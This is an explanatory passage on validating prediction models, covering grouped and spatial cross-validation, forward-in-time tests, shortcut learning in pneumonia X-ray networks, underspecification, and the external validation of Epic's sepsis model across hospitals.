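| Expected squared error | Thermometer model | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
| One plant held out at random | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| A whole tray held out | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| True error for plants in a new tray | 7.1 | 4.6 |

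Holding out single plants at random selects the model that is worse for new trays, because nine plants from the same tray remain in the training set, whereas holding out whole trays selects the better model. But if the nursery only wants to predict more plants in these same five trays, the thermometer model is better, and holding out single plants correctly selects it.

The modeller therefore has to decide what will be new when the model is in use, and hold out whole units of that kind. This means holding out whole patients if the model will be used on new patients, as with the brain recordings described earlier, or whole hospitals if it will be used in new hospitals. Baygin and colleagues note that with only a few hospitals the estimate is very uncertain. They also warn that repeating a split of the wrong kind can give stable scores for the wrong task.

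### Maps and the distance between plots

In mapping, the groups have no clear edges, because nearby places tend to have similar forest, soil and climate, and the similarity fades with distance. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) examines how this affects maps of forest biomass, the weight of living trees per hectare. The data came from inventories of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. Ploton and colleagues trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict the biomass of one-kilometre squares from satellite images, climate, terrain and soil.

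With ten random folds, the predictions explained 53 percent of the variation in biomass (R² = 0.53). When the researchers instead grouped the squares into 44 regional clusters and held out each cluster in turn, R² fell to 0.14 and the typical error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare. Predicting the training average everywhere gave an error that was not much higher, at 82.

They also held out single squares and removed all training squares within a set distance of each one. R² was 0.50 with no minimum distance, about 0.15 at 50 km and close to zero beyond 100 km. A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the random forest at every distance. A square's location could also be predicted to within about 25 km from the satellite and environmental data, so the random forest was probably using those data much as the thermometer model used its readings. The usual check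 for spatial patterns in the model's errors did not reveal a problem.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, drew 500 squares from it, fitted a random forest and compared each validation method's estimate with the actual error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling plans. Random folds were nearly unbiased when the sampled squares were spread across the area, but underestimated the error when the squares were clustered. Both of Ploton and colleagues' spatial methods overestimated the error under every plan, and the method that removed nearby squares did so severely.

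Wadoux and colleagues argue that spatial splits test the model only far from its training data, while most squares on a well-sampled map have a sampled neighbour. They recommend measuring biomass at new locations drawn at random from the whole map. This gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy even if some test locations are next to training locations, because the model also has to predict biomass in squares next to training locations.

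The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ploton and colleagues used plots from logging concessions, in dense clusters separated by large gaps. Wadoux and colleagues also found that random folds overestimate accuracy for this kind of sample. The R² of 0.53 applies to squares next to a plot, and the value near zero applies to squares more than 100 km away. The map's overall accuracy depends on how many of its squares are near a plot.

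Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, turn this into a rule for splitting the data. They measure the distance from each location on the map to its nearest training point, then choose folds so that the held-out points are at similar distances from the points used for fitting. The resulting folds are close to random for a well-scattered sample and closer to regional for a clustered one. In an extended version of the Amazon simulation, the method gave reliable estimates for scattered, patchy and clustered samples.

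Even the spatial folds gave overly optimistic estimates when the model had to predict an entirely new region, because the region contained conditions unlike any in the sample. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy only for an "area of applicability", where the inputs are no more unusual than those encountered in cross-validation. The estimates agreed better with the true error inside this area. The restriction is sensible, but the score then covers less of the map, and two places with similar inputs can still differ in some way that nobody measured.

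### Testing forward in time

Forecasting has the same problem, because a forecaster never has data from after the date being forecast. Suppose an economic index changes each year by an independent random amount with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If a year from the middle of the series is held out, averaging the years on either side predicts it with an expected squared error of 0.5. Using this year's value to predict next year's gives an expected squared error of 1, and using it to predict five years ahead gives 5.

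In a forward-in-time split, the modeller fits on the earlier years and scores on the later ones. To use more of the data, the modeller can fit on years 1 to 10 and predict year 11, then fit on years 1 to 11 and predict year 12, and so on. The first fits use little data, and neighbouring scores come from similar conditions. Ivakhnenko's forecast of the British economy for 1969 was a forward test, but selecting the model on three held-out points was not.

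A forward test can catch changes that have already begun. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on the collection it was developed with, from February 2020 to February 2021. On a second collection from the same institution, which ran until January 2022, the AUC was 0.67. The two periods overlap, so this wasn't a clean test of change over time, but it shows that a model's score can drop even within one institution.

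### A shortcut that improves the held-out score

Holding out whole trays showed that the thermometer was useless for new trays. Shortcuts are harder to find when the modeller doesn't know what the groups are. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They kept each patient's X-rays in a single part of the data, used a separate part to decide when to stop training, and tested on cases they had used for neither purpose.

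A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources, a sound test by the usual standards. Its AUC fell to 0.815 at a third source, in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only about 1 percent of the NIH ones, so a rule that ranked patients by hospital alone had an AUC of 0.861 on the two sources combined. A network could identify which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9 percent of the time, partly from a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient.

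The AUC seems to have fallen from 0.931 to 0.815 mostly because the first figure was inflated. The network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so it did no worse in Indiana than within either hospital. In the pooled data, about nine in ten pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about four in five of the other X-rays came from NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank most pneumonia cases above most of the other X-rays.

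A second experiment isolates the effect better. Zech and colleagues drew samples of 10,000 patients from each source and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sources.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on held-out cases from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
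| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Of the five networks, those with the best held-out AUC did worst in Indiana, so anyone choosing by held-out AUC would have picked the worst one for a new hospital. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but all four networks trained on unbalanced samples had a lower AUC there than the one trained on the balanced sample.

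The researchers could remove this shortcut by balancing the rates because they knew about it. They found another within Mount Sinai, where a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The pneumonia rate was 41 percent on the wards and 33 percent in the emergency department. Holding out whole hospitals would not reveal a shortcut that works in every hospital, such as recognising the portable scanner used for the sickest patients.

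### Equal scores, different models

A held-out score can also fail to separate a good model from a bad one. Suppose greenhouse seedlings grow exactly one leaf a week, so a plant's leaf count equals its age in weeks. The rules "2 × age", "2 × leaves" and "age + leaves" then predict the same height for every greenhouse plant, and no split of any size can distinguish them. Outdoors, plants grow 1.5 cm but only three-quarters of a leaf a week. The true errors there are 10.6 for the age rule, 1.0 for the leaf rule and 3.4 for the sum. Minimum-norm least squares would choose the sum, but there is no particular reason to expect that rule to be right outdoors.

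D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out performance. They distinguish this from the kind of shortcut in the pneumonia study, where using the hospital's identity improved the held-out score, so validation favoured models that used it. In an underspecified problem, the better model does as well as the others on held-out data, but nothing in the procedure favours it, and something as arbitrary as the random seed can determine which model is returned.

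To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues retrained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, changing only details such as the random seed. Ordinary held-out performance stayed about the same. They then compared the models on stress tests, which examine behaviour that the held-out score doesn't cover. In every application, some models with similar held-out scores behaved differently on these tests.

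A stress test can score subgroups separately, use data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, or change one feature of a case and check whether the prediction changes when it shouldn't. It covers only the differences that someone has thought of. For the pneumonia networks, one could erase the metal marker, but that would probably not be enough, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each sufficient to identify the source with at least 95 percent certainty.

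When two models have similar overall scores, data from several times or places can help modellers choose between them. *Validation of prediction models*, a paper on stability across time and geography, recommends the model whose estimated effects vary less between periods and regions. This resembles the unbiasedness criterion with parts A and B taken from different places. If B had consisted of outdoor plants, the coefficient of age would have changed from 2 to 1.5, while the coefficient of leaves would have stayed at 2.

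Researchers who compare methods for coping with such shifts must also decide how to select each method's model. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (October 2026) describes a 2021 study in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared algorithms designed to work under new conditions. With a consistent procedure for choosing settings, carefully tuned ordinary training matched most of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that such an algorithm is incomplete without a method for selecting the model. The 2026 benchmark therefore tunes every method on the original data only, as a user would have to before deployment, and then measures whether the gains persist as the shift grows.

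### The Epic sepsis model at a new hospital

The most direct remedy is to test the finished model where it will be used, a form of what medicine calls external validation. A well-known case involves a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, sold the model, and hundreds of US hospitals were using it when researchers at Michigan Medicine tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the patients.

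Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18 percent of hospitalised patients but missed 67 percent of those with sepsis. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Besides the change of hospital, a difference in how sepsis was defined and timed could also explain the lower AUC. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and didn't credit the model for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. But hospitals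 buy such a model to find patients whose sepsis doctors haven't yet recognised, so the Michigan test was closer to the intended use.

### Why one new site is also only a sample

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (June 2026) cites external tests of the same model at other hospitals, with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital that relied on any one of these tests could have badly overestimated or underestimated how well the model would perform on its own patients.

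In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can train further on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had done this training.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that were correct |
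|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version beat the first at every site, so that ranking looks dependable, but the second version's absolute performance is much less certain. The 95 percent confidence interval for Michigan's AUC runs from 0.81 to 0.83, but it applies to further patients at Michigan, and the AUCs of the other three systems all lie outside it. For a claim about new health systems, the sample size is four. If the four AUCs were a random draw from a normal distribution across such systems, a 95 percent prediction interval for the AUC at the next system would run from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1.

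This variation also occurs outside sepsis. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* tested one model for patients with a type of brain haemorrhage on many separate groups of patients. The model's c-statistic, which equals the AUC for yes-or-no outcomes, averaged 0.74 but ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* calls a single external validation "only a snapshot" of one place, period and group of patients.

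Data from a new site can also leave out some patients. The second Epic model doesn't give reliable scores in the first hour of care until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. They made up 10 percent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30 percent at Michigan, and the AUCs in the table don't cover them.

Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to test the sepsis model on its own patients before relying on it. The clearest reason is that a threshold used at one hospital may not suit another. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 caught 60 percent of cases, and Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer there. A hospital can't work out its own threshold from these figures alone. It has to follow some of its own patients until it knows who developed sepsis.
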